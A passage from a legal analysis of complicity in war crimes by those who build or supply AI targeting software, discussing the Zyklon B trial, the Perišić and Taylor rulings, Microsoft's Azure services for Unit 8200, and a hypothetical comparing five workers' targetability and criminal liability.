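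The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter than customary law about the helper's state of mind, requiring that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Suppose a manager knows that an army will use her company's software to bomb clinics, and renews the contract only for the money. Her knowledge meets the customary standard, but her lawyer at the court would argue that her purpose was profit. The prosecutor might answer with another provision, which covers contributions to a group's crime if the contributor knows the group's intention. The court can try only human beings, so it could prosecute the manager but not the company.

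Courts have also disagreed about when help that serves both lawful and unlawful acts is criminal. In 2013 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's former chief of staff, who had supplied Bosnian Serb forces. The tribunal held that prosecutors had to show that his help was "specifically directed" at crimes and not just at the war effort. That requirement would have protected nearly everyone who sells general-purpose software to an army, but the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected it later that year when it upheld the conviction of Liberia's former president Charles Taylor, and the Yugoslav tribunal abandoned it in 2014.

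The most relevant industrial precedent is the Zyklon B trial, which a British military court held in Hamburg in March 1946. Tesch & Stabenow sold Zyklon B, a poison gas ordinarily used to kill lice and other vermin. The SS used it to murder people at Auschwitz. The firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, said they did not know about the killings.

The prosecution had to prove that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the defendants' firm had supplied the gas and that the defendants knew its purpose. A former bookkeeper testified to seeing a report in which Tesch recorded advising the army to use the gas to kill people. The court convicted Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the British hanged them. The court acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician at the firm, after its legal adviser said that even if Drosihn knew the gas's purpose, he was not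 guilty unless he could influence the supply.

The trial shows that a supplier can be complicit even when its product has innocent uses. The comparison with software is limited, however, because the gas itself killed the victims and a supplier could count the tins it sent to Auschwitz. A software company may support thousands of lawful strikes and a few criminal ones through the same account, without learning which were which.

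*Code of War* (Bechrakis) argues that lawyers did not develop the law of aiding and abetting with such distributed systems in mind, and that it must take account of design choices made long before an attack. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) goes further, proposing that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" so that developers and procurement officers, as well as military commanders, could be liable as superiors. It would also hold people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely.

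The proposal makes sense for commanders who accept a high error rate because the machine is fast, but it fits developers poorly. Superiors are guilty when they fail to prevent or punish crimes by people under their effective control, but a developer who has handed over a program may control neither the program nor the soldiers. Knowing that a tool makes unlawful results more likely also falls short of knowing that one is assisting a crime. The Hamburg court convicted a distant supplier without new doctrine, so proving what a supplier knew is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the definition of complicity.

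### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the recordings had helped officers research and identify bombing targets in Gaza.

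Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that Israel used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report, it opened another review. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including Israel's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for the unit but continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

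The company's stated reason was that its contract terms do not allow mass surveillance of civilians. It did not admit helping with any crime, and the published facts do not prove that it did. A prosecutor would have to identify a criminal attack, show that the stored calls had a substantial effect on it, and prove that a particular manager knew. The International Criminal Court claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member, although Israel is not.

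Even so, after the August report, a Microsoft manager who had been unaware of the recordings could no longer claim ignorance, and continued service would have been much harder to defend than past service. Withdrawal limits only what a company contributes from then on.

### The five workers, guilty and targetable

The strike on the air-defence launcher was lawful, so none of the five workers assisted a war crime. The contract analyst therefore committed no international crime, but he was a lawful target while he worked on the strike.

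Suppose commanders in the same campaign secretly decide to bomb functioning clinics. The officers who order these attacks are war criminals. Each worker's legal position depends on what that worker does and knows.

| Worker | Conduct and knowledge | Lawful target, on Melzer's reading? | Guilty of aiding a war crime, under customary law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home engineer | Improves the general model after reading news of the attacks | No | Probably not, since the effect on any attack is slight |
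| Labeller | Marks clinics in old images to train the detector, knowing why the army wants them | No | Possibly, if his labels make a substantial difference |
| Headquarters engineer | Tunes the detector to find clinics throughout the campaign, knowing the plan | No | Probably |
| Contract analyst | Sends a clinic's coordinates for a strike, honestly believing it is a barracks | Yes, while doing so | No |
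| Logistics contractor | Assigns a missile to the strike and sees only a target number | Yes, while doing so | No |

The headquarters engineer is the clearest example of someone whom the enemy may not attack but a court may convict. She keeps her protection from attack because she works for no particular operation, but she knowingly makes the crimes easier to commit. If she does so only to keep her job, the International Criminal Court's purpose requirement might prevent her conviction there. The analyst, by contrast, is a lawful target while he makes the mistake that kills the clinic's patients, but he lacks the knowledge that would make him an accomplice.

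The difference is justified because an enemy may kill a direct participant without a trial, on the basis of what soldiers can find out at the time. On Melzer's reading, direct participation therefore covers only acts that belong to a concrete operation. A criminal court examines the evidence afterwards, hears a defence and can take months to establish what a person knew, so criminal liability can safely cover acts much further removed from the attack.

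The labeller's government considers itself outside the war but supplied some of the images. It did not become a party to the conflict if it only sent old images to train the detector, but it may have if it sent the live image of the launcher to help with that night's strike, regardless of how its ministers described the image. The labeller's work for a private company does not count against the government. Nor did the government help to violate IHL, because the launcher was a lawful target. But if the state it helped had started the war illegally, the government may have assisted an act of aggression, even if every missile hit a lawful target.
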